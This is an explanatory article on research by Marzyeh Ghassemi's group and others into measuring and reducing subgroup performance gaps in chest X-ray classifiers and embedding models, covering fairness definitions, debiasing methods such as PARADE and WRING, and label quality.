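# Marzyeh Ghassemi's work on reducing subgroup performance gaps in medical and representation models

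## Subgroup gaps, and what it means to reduce them

A machine-learning model can be accurate on average but perform worse for some groups of people than for others. For example, a model that reads chest X-rays may miss disease more often in women than in men. A subgroup gap is a difference of this kind between groups, on a stated measure of performance. Debiasing is any change to the data, the training or the finished model that aims to shrink these gaps.

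Marzyeh Ghassemi is an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). She leads Healthy ML, a group that aims to develop robust, private and fair machine learning for health. Its main papers on subgroup gaps are collaborations, with Natalie Dullerud, Haoran Zhang, Yuzhe Yang and Walter Gerych as first authors.

### The chest X-ray audit of 2020

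A classifier gives each X-ray a score between 0 and 1 for each disease, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or no. The true positive rate is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the disease whom it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates or leaves them unchanged, so catching more disease this way usually means accepting more false alarms.

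Ghassemi and colleagues in Toronto and at MIT measured subgroup gaps before they worked on reducing them. In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on each of three public collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and ChestX-ray8 from the US National Institutes of Health. Each network predicted 14 diagnostic labels, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. They trained a fourth network on all three collections together, about 707,000 images, using the eight labels the collections share. For every label, they compared true positive rates between groups of patients. The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest group rates in percentage points, averaged over the labels. Only MIMIC-CXR included data on race and insurance.

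| Patients grouped by | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | ChestX-ray8 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 7.2 | 6.2 | 19.0 | 4.5 |
| Age | 24.5 | 27.0 | 41.3 | 21.5 |
| Race | 22.6 | – | – | – |
| Insurance | 10.0 | – | – | – |

The gaps mostly disfavored groups that were already disadvantaged. In MIMIC-CXR, the true positive rate was lower for women than for men on 10 of 13 disease labels. Hispanic patients fell below the median group on 9 labels, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, on 10. The widest racial gap was 44 percentage points, for pneumonia.

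Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found only limited evidence that a model does worse on groups it has rarely seen. They tested whether the model did better for a group on the labels where that group made up a larger share of the sick patients, and found a statistically significant link for 6 of 33 groups. This is a correlation across labels, and they did not retrain the networks with more patients from the neglected groups. The gaps were smaller in the combined collection, which suggests that collecting more data could help, but that average covers eight labels and the others cover 14, so they aren't directly comparable.

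Some of the individual numbers are also unreliable. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports and made mistakes. In ChestX-ray8, the age gap for emphysema was 100 points, probably because some age groups had very few cases. Patients over 80 made up about 1% of that collection.

A gap in true positive rates also depends on the threshold. A model may separate sick from healthy patients equally well in two groups but give one group higher scores, so that the same threshold catches a larger share of the disease in that group. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. It doesn't depend on a threshold, and a value of 0.5 corresponds to random guessing and 1 to a perfect ranking. The networks in CheXclusion had average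 AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.86, close to the best published results of the time, so poor overall performance does not explain their gaps.

The AUROC does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In a calibrated model, about 40 of every 100 patients with a score of 40% have the disease. If all the model's scores were halved, the ranking of patients and the AUROC would stay the same, but a patient whose real risk is 40% would get a score of 20%.

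### Gaps in newer models

The networks of 2020 learned from disease labels. Many newer medical models learn from images paired with text, and one might hope that they would escape whatever biases the labels carry. A vision-language model represents each image and each text by an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar items lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *u* and *v*:

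$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. To test an X-ray for pneumonia, a user embeds one sentence saying that the patient has pneumonia and another saying that the patient does not, then checks which embedding is closer to that of the image.

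Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, audited CheXzero, a model of this kind. Ghassemi was not a co-author. They compared CheXzero with three board-certified radiologists on 666 X-rays from CheXpert. It matched or beat the radiologists at detecting three conditions, with AUROCs between 0.917 and 0.938. But its gaps in missed disease by sex, age and race were larger than theirs, especially between combined groups such as Black women and white men. The study used only three radiologists and averaged their assessments, which may have evened out some of the disparities of any single radiologist, so it is better evidence that CheXzero's gaps were larger than of how much larger they were.

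The same audit covered 48 findings in PadChest, a Spanish collection. The gap between women and men exceeded 5 points for 31 of them, and the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45. Training without disease labels did not consistently widen or narrow the gaps. A conventional network trained on labels had wider gaps than CheXzero on MIMIC-CXR, but generally narrower ones on the four other collections.

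Yang and colleagues suspected that demographic information in CheXzero's embeddings contributed to the gaps. A simple classifier using the embeddings of 480 X-rays could identify women with an AUROC of 0.92 and Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78, while the radiologists did barely better than chance at identifying a patient's race. A model with such information could take a demographic shortcut, using signs of age, sex or race instead of signs of disease.

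However, a model does not necessarily use the demographic information it encodes. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) attached different classifiers to Rad-DINO, a large model pretrained on chest X-rays. Subgroup gaps remained whichever classifier they used. The model's early layers encoded race most weakly, yet classifiers built on those layers had some of the largest gaps. How well race can be predicted from an embedding may therefore be a poor measure of unfairness.

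Not every audit finds a gap. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested five open models on 6,048 yes-or-no questions about X-rays. They gave every sex and age group the same mix of findings, with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, because an unbiased model can appear to perform unequally across groups that have different illnesses. After correcting for multiple tests, they found no disparity by sex or age. However, two of the five models missed all 432 cases of pneumothorax (collapsed lung), so they had no subgroup gap in detecting it.

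### Equal performance or a better worst case

This bears on what debiasing should aim for. Group fairness is the aim of equal performance across groups, whatever the level. A common form in medical studies is equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined as follows for a yes-or-no prediction *Ŷ*, a true answer *Y* and two groups, *A* = 0 and *A* = 1:

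$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

The equation requires equal true positive rates when *y* = 1 and equal false positive rates when *y* = 0. CheXclusion used only the true positive rate condition.

Minimax fairness is the aim of making the worst-served group's error as low as possible. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, developed training algorithms for it. In its basic form, the best model *h\** in a class of models *H* is

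$$h^{*} = \arg\min_{h \in H} \; \max_{g \in G} \; \varepsilon_g(h)$$

where *ε<sub>g</sub>(h)* is the error of model *h* on group *g*. For each model, one finds the group with the highest error. Then one picks the model for which that highest error is lowest.

The same models can rank in opposite orders under the two aims. Suppose models A, B and C all raise false alarms for 10% of the healthy patients in each of two groups, and differ only in how much disease they find.

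| Model | Disease found, group 1 | Disease found, group 2 | Gap | Disease missed in the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 20% |
| B | 75% | 75% | none | 25% |
| C | 92% | 83% | 9 points | 17% |

B satisfies equalized odds exactly, so it is the best of the three by the standard of equality, but it is the worst by the minimax standard, which favors C. With 1,000 sick patients in each group, A would miss 300 people, B 500 and C 250. A hospital that replaced A with B would close the gap but miss 200 more cases, including 50 in the group that equality was meant to help. Closing a gap by making the model worse for the better-served group, or for everyone, is called levelling down.

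The fixed rate of false alarms matters in this example because, as Diana and colleagues point out, a model can trivially avoid missing disease by labeling everyone sick.

They also give a general reason to prefer minimax fairness. If a model has the same error in every group, say 25%, then a minimax model from the same class has, by definition, a worst-group error of at most 25%. So no group can do worse under the minimax model than under the equal-error one, and some may do better.

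In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that developers end up with models like B because they demand equality and then keep as much accuracy as possible. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers first move some uncertain Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk", which catches more cancer but also causes more false alarms. Once there are too many false alarms, the developers can still shrink the gap by moving uncertain white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". This reduces accuracy only slightly, because the model was unsure about those patients, but it doesn't help any Black patients. Reporting only the size of the gap would hide this.

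Minimax fairness has a weakness too, because it depends only on the results for the worst-served group. A fourth model that found 99% of disease in group 1 and 83% in group 2 would tie with C, although its gap is 16 points. Mittelstadt and colleagues still see measures of equality as useful warnings that something may be wrong, but object to using them to decide which model to deploy. Nobody knows the lowest worst-group error that a large neural network could reach, so Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, treat minimax fairness as a relative standard, under which one model is fairer than another if its worst-served group has a lower error.

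### The conflict with calibration

Equalized odds also conflicts with calibration. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered scores that are calibrated within each group, so that a score of 20% means a 20% risk for both women and men. They added a version of equalized odds for scores, which requires the average score among sick people to be the same in every group, and likewise among healthy people. They proved that scores can meet all these conditions only if the model predicts perfectly or the disease is equally common in the groups. Even meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal disease rates.

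Many diseases are more common in the old than in the young, and no X-ray model predicts them perfectly. A developer who enforces equalized odds between age groups must therefore give up calibration in at least one of them. The same score will then correspond to different risks in different age groups, so a doctor who treats everyone scoring above 20% will in effect apply different standards to them. As Zhang and colleagues note, no such impossibility theorem applies to minimax fairness, although someone still has to decide which error to minimize.

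### Three families of remedy

One family of debiasing methods changes how much each training example counts. Standard training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average error over all examples regardless of group, so larger groups count more. Balanced ERM does the same on data resampled so that each group appears equally often. GroupDRO adjusts the weights during training, raising them for the groups that currently have the highest error. Just Train Twice works without group labels. It trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong.

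Methods in the second family leave the examples alone and change the goal of training. Many add a penalty to the usual objective:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{difference between groups}$$

The number *λ* sets how heavily a difference counts, and setting it to zero removes the penalty. Another method trains a second network, called an adversary, to predict the patient's group from the model's output, and trains the model to make those predictions fail. Dullerud's 2022 study of image embeddings tested a related method, which separates group information from the rest of the embedding during training. Zhang and colleagues compared penalties and adversaries with reweighting on chest X-rays.

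The third family edits the embeddings of a finished model, so developers don't have to retrain it. Projection deletes the directions in the embedding space that distinguish the groups. WRING, the 2026 method that MIT News describes in *Solving the “Whac-a-mole dilemma”*, instead rotates selected coordinates, which is meant to leave the model's other relationships intact.

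## Experiments on image embeddings

Developers often train one large network and then build several small classifiers on its embeddings. If the embeddings work worse for some groups, the classifiers may inherit the problem. In *Is Fairness Only Metric Deep?*, Dullerud, Roth and colleagues (2022) used photographs of birds, cars and faces to measure how much of the problem carries over to the classifiers and to test a remedy.

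Ghassemi and her colleagues studied deep metric learning, which trains a neural network so that distance between embeddings reflects similarity in meaning. Training often uses triplets of images: an anchor, a second image of the same class and a third of a different class. The loss is high when the anchor lies closer to the third image than to the second, so training pulls each class together and pushes different classes apart. Image search and face recognition use such embeddings because they can also compare images of classes absent from the training data.

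### Three definitions of a fair embedding

Equalized odds measures fairness in yes-or-no predictions, so it does not apply directly to embeddings. Dullerud and colleagues therefore built a benchmark, finDML, around three of their own definitions of fairness.

The first concerns neighbors. For each image *x*, one checks whether at least one of its *k* nearest neighbors belongs to the same class. The embedding is fair if the chance of this is equal for any two groups *a* and *b*:

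$$\Pr_{x \in X_a}\big(\exists\, \tilde{x} \in NN_k(x) : Y(\tilde{x}) = Y(x)\big) = \Pr_{x \in X_b}\big(\exists\, \tilde{x} \in NN_k(x) : Y(\tilde{x}) = Y(x)\big)$$

Here *X<sub>a</sub>* is the set of images from group *a*, *NN<sub>k</sub>(x)* is the set of the *k* nearest neighbors of *x*, and *Y* is the class. When *k* = 1, each side of the equation is a group's recall@1, the share of its images whose nearest neighbor has the same class.

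The second definition requires the average squared distance between two images of the same class to be equal across groups, and the average squared distance between two images of different classes to be equal across groups as well. An embedding that places one group's classes closer together than another's violates this definition.

The third definition requires an equal spread of features. An embedding may have hundreds of dimensions, but if a group's images vary along only a few of them, those images are hard to tell apart. Dullerud and colleagues calculate how much a group's embeddings vary in each direction and compare that with a perfectly even spread. This definition needs no class labels, so it applies even before anyone knows what the embedding will be used for.

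### Balanced data did not repair the embedding

The bird and car collections in finDML have similar numbers of images in every class, so Dullerud and colleagues created an imbalance. They picked 50 classes at random, removed 90% of those classes' training images and added images of the other classes to keep the total the same. They repeated this for 10 random draws. Networks trained on the original images served as a control.

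They then froze each network and trained ordinary classifiers, such as logistic regression, on its embeddings of the original, balanced images. If balanced data at this stage could correct for the earlier imbalance, the gap between the 50 depleted classes and the rest should have closed.

The gap between subgroups persisted in classifiers built on the embeddings. With one common training recipe (margin loss with distance-weighted sampling), the recall@1 gap on the bird images was 0.017 in the control and 0.212 after imbalanced training. The accuracy gap of a logistic regression built on the embedding rose from 0.014 to 0.131. Three other recipes had accuracy gaps of 0.016 to 0.020 in the control and 0.131 to 0.179 with the imbalance. On the car images, even a mild imbalance of 40 to 60 widened the gaps of a random forest classifier. Dullerud and colleagues concluded that developers have to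 correct this kind of bias in the embedding because they can't correct it in the classifiers that use the embedding.

### The case for retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. One of their test cases was Waterbirds, a dataset of composite images in which waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. The groups are the four combinations of bird and background. A network with standard training was right on only 73.8% of images in its worst group, because it relied on the background. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray, the same network reached 93.7%. A network trained only on birds over their usual backgrounds went from 38.4% to 94%. A network trained on gray backgrounds from the start reached 95.5%.

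So the networks had learned to recognize the birds, but their last layer gave the background too much weight. The remedy was to keep the rest of the network and train a new last layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group. In the main comparison, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on a hair-color task with CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, 1% of which show blond men. Average accuracy fell by about four points in both cases. GroupDRO, which trains the whole network with group labels, did about as well, with 91.4% and 88.9%. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes last-layer retraining as the state of the art for this kind of problem.

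The two results are compatible if the networks had different faults. Waterbirds has more than a thousand training images of each type of bird, and only certain combinations of bird and background are rare. What a network learns about waterbirds over water also helps it recognize waterbirds over land. In the finDML experiment, the species were rare. The collection has about 60 images per species, half of them for training, and a depleted species kept only about three of those. A network can't learn much about what sets a species apart from three images. A new last layer can change the weight given to existing features, but it can't add features that the network never learned.

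Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar limit using images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit perfectly predicted the label during training, a new last layer could not distinguish cars from trucks well. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) also note in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that the method depends on the network having learned the relevant features. In their experiments, the benefit came mainly from better group balance in the held-out data. The classifiers in the finDML experiment also had balanced data, so imbalance does not explain their remaining gaps.

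Missing features are therefore the most likely explanation, but neither team tested it directly. Another difference between the experiments is that Dullerud and colleagues trained their classifiers partly on images the network had already seen. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing training images works much worse than using held-out ones. Some of the finDML gap might have closed with new images, so "cannot" is too strong a conclusion. For a developer, retraining the last layer on held-out, balanced data is a first step that takes little compute. If a gap remains, that suggests the embedding needs improvement.

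### PARADE: separating group from class during training

Dullerud and colleagues' own remedy, Partial Attribute De-correlation (PARADE), changes how the network learns its embedding. The network splits at its last layer into two embeddings. One learns to place images of the same class close together, and the other learns to place images of the same group, such as people with the same skin tone, close together. A third part of the training pushes the two embeddings to have as little in common as possible. The total loss is

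$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PARADE}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}} - \rho\, c$$

The first two terms are ordinary metric-learning losses, one for each embedding. The quantity *c* measures how strongly the embeddings correlate after a small helper network has transformed the group embedding to match the class embedding as closely as it can. Subtracting *c* trains the helper to find correlations. The method flips the sign of the training signal between the helper and the embeddings, a trick known as gradient reversal, so the same term trains the embeddings to be uncorrelated.

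After training, developers discard the group embedding and use only the class embedding, so they need group labels only during training. The separation is partial because both embeddings share a network, which keeps some information about the group. The weights *α* and *ρ* control how much it keeps. Dullerud and colleagues recommend a minimax criterion, choosing the weights that maximize performance in the group where the model performs worst.

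The experiments compared the same training recipes with and without PARADE. The table gives gaps averaged over three runs. The accuracy is that of a logistic regression trained on the embeddings. LFW (Labeled Faces in the Wild) has no recall@1 figures because many people in it appear in only one photograph.

| Images and groups | Recall@1 gap, standard | Recall@1 gap, PARADE | Accuracy gap, standard | Accuracy gap, PARADE |
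|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, skin tone | 0.122 | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.131 |
| LFW, race | – | – | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| Birds, color (margin loss) | 0.176 | 0.172 | 0.153 | 0.163 |
| Birds, color (triplet loss) | 0.195 | 0.172 | 0.154 | 0.148 |

On LFW and the birds, the changes in the classifier's accuracy gap are smaller than the variation between runs. The only clear change is on CelebA, where PARADE widened that gap even though it had narrowed the gap in the embedding, making the embedding fairer by the first finDML definition.

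Dullerud and colleagues found that on CelebA, PARADE narrowed the accuracy gap between light skin tones and the two medium-dark ones but widened it for the darkest, which makes up less than 1% of the images. With so few examples, the network probably could not learn to tell these faces apart by other features, and PARADE discouraged it from using skin tone. Dullerud and colleagues suggest combining the method with extra sampling of rare groups. PARADE also slightly lowers overall performance, so some gaps may have narrowed because accuracy fell for the groups that had done better.

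### WRING: why removing one bias can enlarge another

PARADE deals only with the attributes developers choose and label in advance, and a model can have biases that nobody has thought to check. *Wring Out the Bias* (Gerych, Parent and colleagues, 2026) shows that projection, a common way of editing a finished model's embeddings, tends to make those other biases worse. Gerych, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already run into this problem with an earlier method, *BendVLM*. When they debiased a vision-language model for gender, a measure of racial skew in its search results rose from 0.606 to 0.837. When they left out the projection step, it was 0.594.

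Suppose that a user searches a collection of dog photographs, and that *v* is the embedding of the search text. Gerych and colleagues define its bias between two groups, with embeddings *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub>, as a difference in cosine similarity:

$$\text{bias}(v, d_1, d_2) = \cos(v, d_1) - \cos(v, d_2)$$

If the text is closer to labradors than to pit bulls, the search will favor labradors. Projection removes a different bias, between indoor and outdoor photographs, by subtracting *Pv*, the part of *v* that lies in the directions for indoors and outdoors. The result, *v* − *Pv*, is equally unrelated to both.

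Now suppose that the breed directions are orthogonal (at right angles) to the background directions. Subtracting *Pv* then leaves the dot product of *v* with each breed direction as it was, but makes *v* shorter. Cosine similarity divides by length, so every similarity to a breed grows, and so does the difference between breeds:

$$\text{bias}(v - Pv,\, d_1, d_2) = \frac{\lVert v \rVert}{\lVert v - Pv \rVert}\; \text{bias}(v, d_1, d_2)$$

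The factor is greater than 1 whenever projection removes anything. If *Pv* is a tenth as long as *v*, the other biases grow by 0.5%, but if it is six-tenths as long, they grow by 25%. The damage is therefore greatest for searches with the most bias to remove. Gerych told MIT News that with projection "you inadvertently squish everything around."

WRING (Weighted Rotational DebiasING) fills the hole that projection leaves:

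$$v_{\text{WRING}} = v - Pv + \lVert Pv \rVert\, w$$

Here *w* is a unit vector that lies in the directions for the target concept and is equally similar to every group in that concept. If the columns of a matrix *A* are the group embeddings, scaled to length 1, then *w* points in the direction *A*(*A*<sup>T</sup>*A*)<sup>−1</sup>**1**, where **1** is a column of ones. The new part is as long as the part it replaces, so *v* keeps its original length. In effect, WRING rotates *v* until it is equally close to indoors and outdoors.

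In a small four-dimensional example, the first two axes stand for indoors and outdoors, and the last two for labrador and pit bull. The search text has the embedding *v* = (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0), which has length 1.

| | Embedding | Background bias | Breed bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| After projection | (0, 0, 0.8, 0) | 0 | 1.0 |
| After WRING | (0.424, 0.424, 0.8, 0) | 0 | 0.8 |

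Projection leaves a vector of length 0.8 that lies entirely along the labrador direction, so the breed bias rises to 0.8/0.8 = 1. WRING splits the 0.6 component equally between the first two axes (0.6/√2 ≈ 0.424 each) and does not affect the breed bias.

### Where the guarantee ends

WRING is certain to leave another bias unchanged only if the concept behind that bias is orthogonal to the target. Suppose the model associates labradors with the outdoors, so the labrador direction is (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) instead. The original breed bias is then 0.64. Projection raises it to 0.80, and WRING raises it to 0.89 because it moves the search text toward outdoors and therefore toward labradors. In simulations with overlapping concepts, Gerych and colleagues found that projection increased other biases more than WRING did, but this example shows the reverse can happen.

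In practice, many concepts are close to orthogonal. In the face datasets FairFace and CelebA, the average cosine similarity between race and gender directions was at most 0.03. In a dataset of clothing images, the average similarity among season, color and gender directions reached 0.23.

Gerych and colleagues tested WRING on three CLIP models. In the face collections, they searched for words such as "intelligent" or "untrustworthy". They measured bias by how far a group's share of the top results differed from its share of the whole collection. Averaged over their tests, projection and WRING both cut the targeted bias by about two-thirds or more, from between 0.135 and 0.167 to below 0.05. Projection increased untargeted bias by an average of 27%, 21% and 5% on the three models, while WRING changed it by less than 2% on each.

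For these results, the researchers found each group's direction by averaging images with group labels. When they used text descriptions such as "a photo of a man" instead, neither method helped much, and the target bias rose on two of the three models. WRING therefore needs labeled data, and it can also reduce accuracy. On the clothing images, one model's accuracy at finding tops fell from 81% to 63% after debiasing for color, although most other results changed less.

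Another test used CelebA to predict hair color after debiasing for gender. Gerych and colleagues also included FairerCLIP, a method that requires labels and training. The table shows the lowest accuracy of any group and, in brackets, the accuracy gap between groups, both in percentage points.

| Method | Gender (target) | Age | Skin tone | Nose shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 72.78 (17.02) | 87.42 (1.57) | 86.36 (5.30) | 85.88 (5.04) |
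| FairerCLIP | 84.78 (11.71) | 82.66 (13.49) | 83.33 (12.75) | 84.21 (13.47) |
| Projection | 78.89 (11.87) | 85.14 (5.05) | 85.30 (6.36) | 84.55 (7.33) |
| WRING | 80.56 (9.24) | 85.59 (4.07) | 85.00 (8.88) | 85.22 (5.22) |

WRING raised worst-group accuracy for gender by almost 8 points, more than projection but less than FairerCLIP, and left the smallest gender gap of the four. But the skin-tone gap grew from 5.30 to 8.88 points, more than it did under projection. The worst-served skin-tone group lost only 1.4 points of accuracy, so most of the widening probably came from gains in the better-served group. This is a small loss by the minimax standard but a clear worsening by the standard of equality. Gerych and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

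The skin-tone result is consistent with the mathematics, which concerns the similarity between a text and a group direction, while accuracy depends on the similarity between texts and individual photographs. A photograph of a person carries information about both gender and skin tone, so rotating the text in the gender directions can change which photographs the model gets right, even if gender and skin tone are orthogonal.

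### Other kinds of model

So far, WRING applies mainly to CLIP-type models, which summarize a whole image in one embedding. Gerych told MIT News that generative models, which produce text, are the next step. These models typically represent an image by many embeddings, one for each small piece. In *GGSS* (August 2026), Sun, Chen and colleagues introduced a debiasing method for such models that also uses rotation. They cite WRING but do not test against it. They compare their method with ten others, including two versions of BendVLM. One of these versions severely damaged two of the four models tested. On a test of general ability, the score of one of the two fell from 53.6% to 6.9%. They attribute this to the difficulty of adapting a method made for CLIP, which is a reason not to assume that WRING would transfer easily.

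Neither the PARADE paper nor the WRING paper tested its method on medical images. CheXzero, the chest X-ray model whose gaps exceeded those of radiologists, is a CLIP-type model, so developers could in principle apply WRING to it. But because disease rates differ by age, such a model may represent age and disease in overlapping directions. Debiasing for age could then change how the model detects disease.

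## The chest X-ray comparison of debiasing methods, and the check of its labels

The main evidence on medical images from Ghassemi and her colleagues is a comparison of ten training methods on chest X-rays. Zhang and colleagues believed it was the first of its kind in medical imaging. They also checked the labels it depends on.

### The design

The comparison used every image in MIMIC-CXR (376,206) and CheXpert (222,792). For each collection, Zhang and colleagues trained separate yes-or-no classifiers for pneumothorax, fracture and "No Finding", the label for an X-ray with nothing abnormal. They grouped patients by sex, by race and ethnicity (white, Black or other) and by age (four bands from 18–40 to over 80).

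Every classifier was a DenseNet-121, a common image network, pretrained on everyday photographs. Zhang and colleagues set aside a sixth of the images for testing and divided the rest into five parts. For each setting of each method, they trained five models, each with a different part held out, and kept the setting with the highest average AUROC in the worst-served group. They then calculated 95% confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which meant recalculating the results on 250 random resamples of the test images and models.

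| Aim | Method | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Simple baselines | Standard training | Minimizes average error and ignores groups |
| | Balanced training | Samples every group equally often |
| | Stratified training | Trains a separate model for each group |
| Equalized odds | Adversarial | Trains the model so that a second network cannot guess the group from its scores |
| | MMDMatch | Penalizes differences between groups in the whole distribution of scores |
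| | MeanMatch | Penalizes differences between groups in the average score |
| | FairALM | Treats equal error rates as a constraint and penalizes violations |
| A better worst case | GroupDRO | Gives more weight to groups with high error |
| | ARL | Lets a second network put weight on hard examples, without group labels |
| | JTT (Just Train Twice) | Trains again with more weight on the first model's mistakes |

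The four methods that aim at equalized odds compare scores separately among patients with and without the label. They also sample the groups equally, so comparing them with balanced training shows what the rest of each method adds.

### No method beat balanced training

Zhang and colleagues focus on the "No Finding" label in MIMIC-CXR, which they describe as representative of their other results. The model with standard training had significant gaps on many measures, and all ten methods produced models that did much worse on older patients.

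No method significantly outperformed balanced training for the worst-served group on any measure. JTT and ARL seemed to produce worse models with poorer calibration, and GroupDRO did not significantly improve results. Balanced training sometimes beat standard and stratified training, especially on AUROC.

The confidence intervals don't rule out a small benefit. The groups were also fairly large. Patients over 80, the smallest group in MIMIC-CXR, made up 13% of the collection, whereas the depleted bird species in Dullerud's experiment had about three training images each. Giving a group more weight may not help much if the model does badly on it for some reason other than a shortage of examples.

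### Equal error rates at everyone's expense

The methods for equalized odds did not close the gaps in true and false positive rates in this comparison. The selection rule had favored weak penalties because strong ones lowered the worst group's AUROC. Zhang and colleagues therefore raised the penalty weight, *λ*, in steps for three of the methods (Adversarial, MMDMatch and MeanMatch), with patients grouped by race and ethnicity.

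At high values of *λ*, all three reached equalized odds, but AUROC fell sharply, calibration worsened and no group gained, which is levelling down. Whenever the true positive rate rose, the false positive rate rose too.

A model that gives every patient the same score satisfies equalized odds, although it cannot tell the sick from the healthy. A penalty that only compares groups can therefore push a model toward less informative scores. Not every way of achieving equalized odds has been shown to have this effect, because Zhang and colleagues left FairALM out of the experiment and did not test methods that adjust a finished model, such as setting a different threshold for each group.

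### A radiologist checks the labels

The labels came from the CheXpert labeler, a program that applies hand-written rules to radiologists' reports. A board-certified radiologist on the team read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the program had marked "No Finding", about 200 for each combination of sex and ethnicity. The radiologist saw only the text of the reports and agreed that 64.1% of them had no finding.

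Agreement did not differ significantly by sex, ethnicity or combinations of the two, but it did differ by age. It was highest for patients aged 18 to 40 and lowest for those over 80. Since the models also performed worst on the oldest patients, Zhang and colleagues suggest that bad labels may partly explain the age gap.

Wrong labels can contribute to the performance gap between subgroups in two ways. In training, the model can learn to treat some signs of disease as normal. In testing, a correct detection of disease counts as an error if the patient's label is "No Finding". The part of the gap that comes from wrong test labels is measurement error, and a better training method would not remove it.

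The "No Finding" label is least reliable for the oldest patients, but this does not necessarily mean that the program labels their reports less accurately. Fewer older patients have normal X-rays, which could make the label less reliable even if the program were equally accurate at every age. The program labeled 63% of the images from the youngest group "No Finding", but only 23% of those from the oldest. Suppose that at every age it gives that label to 90% of normal reports and, wrongly, to 20% of abnormal ones. If 60% of young patients' reports are normal, 87% of their "No Finding" labels will be correct. If 20% of old patients' reports are normal, only 53% will be.

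The check relied on one reader and covered only reports that the program had labeled normal, so it does not give the program's overall error rate. Zhang and colleagues also warn that older patients often have several illnesses, which makes their reports harder for a human to label too. But the low figure probably does not just reflect how that one reader judged the reports. For *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset*, two radiologists checked 1,000 reports labeled by similar software and found that 70% of the "No Finding" labels were correct. They found no errors in the pneumothorax labels. If those labels are also good in MIMIC-CXR, bad labels cannot be the only reason that debiasing failed, because the results for pneumothorax were similar.

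### A test against hospital outcomes

Zhang and colleagues also looked for label bias without relying on the reports. They linked 42,877 X-rays taken during hospital stays to the patients' records and chose three outcomes that should be more common when an X-ray is normal: surviving the stay, staying at most 10 days in total, and staying at most seven days after the X-ray.

The test compares outcomes across groups for patients who received the same "No Finding" score from a model with standard training. Those outcomes should be similar if a given score corresponds to the same state of health in every group and equally healthy patients have similar outcomes regardless of group.

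The model's calibration did not differ significantly between groups when measured against the original labels, but it did when measured against patient outcomes. At the same score, patients in the "other" ethnic category were more likely to die in hospital and to stay longer, and length of stay differed significantly between age groups. A model can therefore seem equally well calibrated for every group when it is tested on the same kind of labels it was trained on, even if its scores correspond to different outcomes in different groups.

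However, the test can't determine whether the labels are at fault. An 85-year-old may die of something that a chest X-ray doesn't show, or stay in hospital longer while waiting for a place in a nursing home. The outcomes also conflict. Patients over 80 were the most likely to die in hospital (about 10% did), but they were the most likely to have a short stay too. At least one of these outcomes must be a poor guide to how healthy the oldest patients were. Zhang and colleagues call the test a proof of concept, and it is more useful as a reason to investigate the labels than as a measure of their bias.

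### When to leave a gap open

Zhang and colleagues argue from these results that developers should find out why a gap exists before they try to close it. If the labels are wrong, developers need better ones. If disease is harder to detect in older patients because they have several conditions at once, forcing equal performance could leave everyone worse off. Training methods can't fix some causes. For instance, Black patients in US emergency departments are less likely than white patients to receive diagnostic imaging.

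They recommend that developers report many measures for each group, including calibration, and choose a model only if no other model does better for one group without doing worse for another. They also lean toward using the most accurate model with the same risk threshold for everyone. In their experiments, that model would most likely be one with standard or balanced training.

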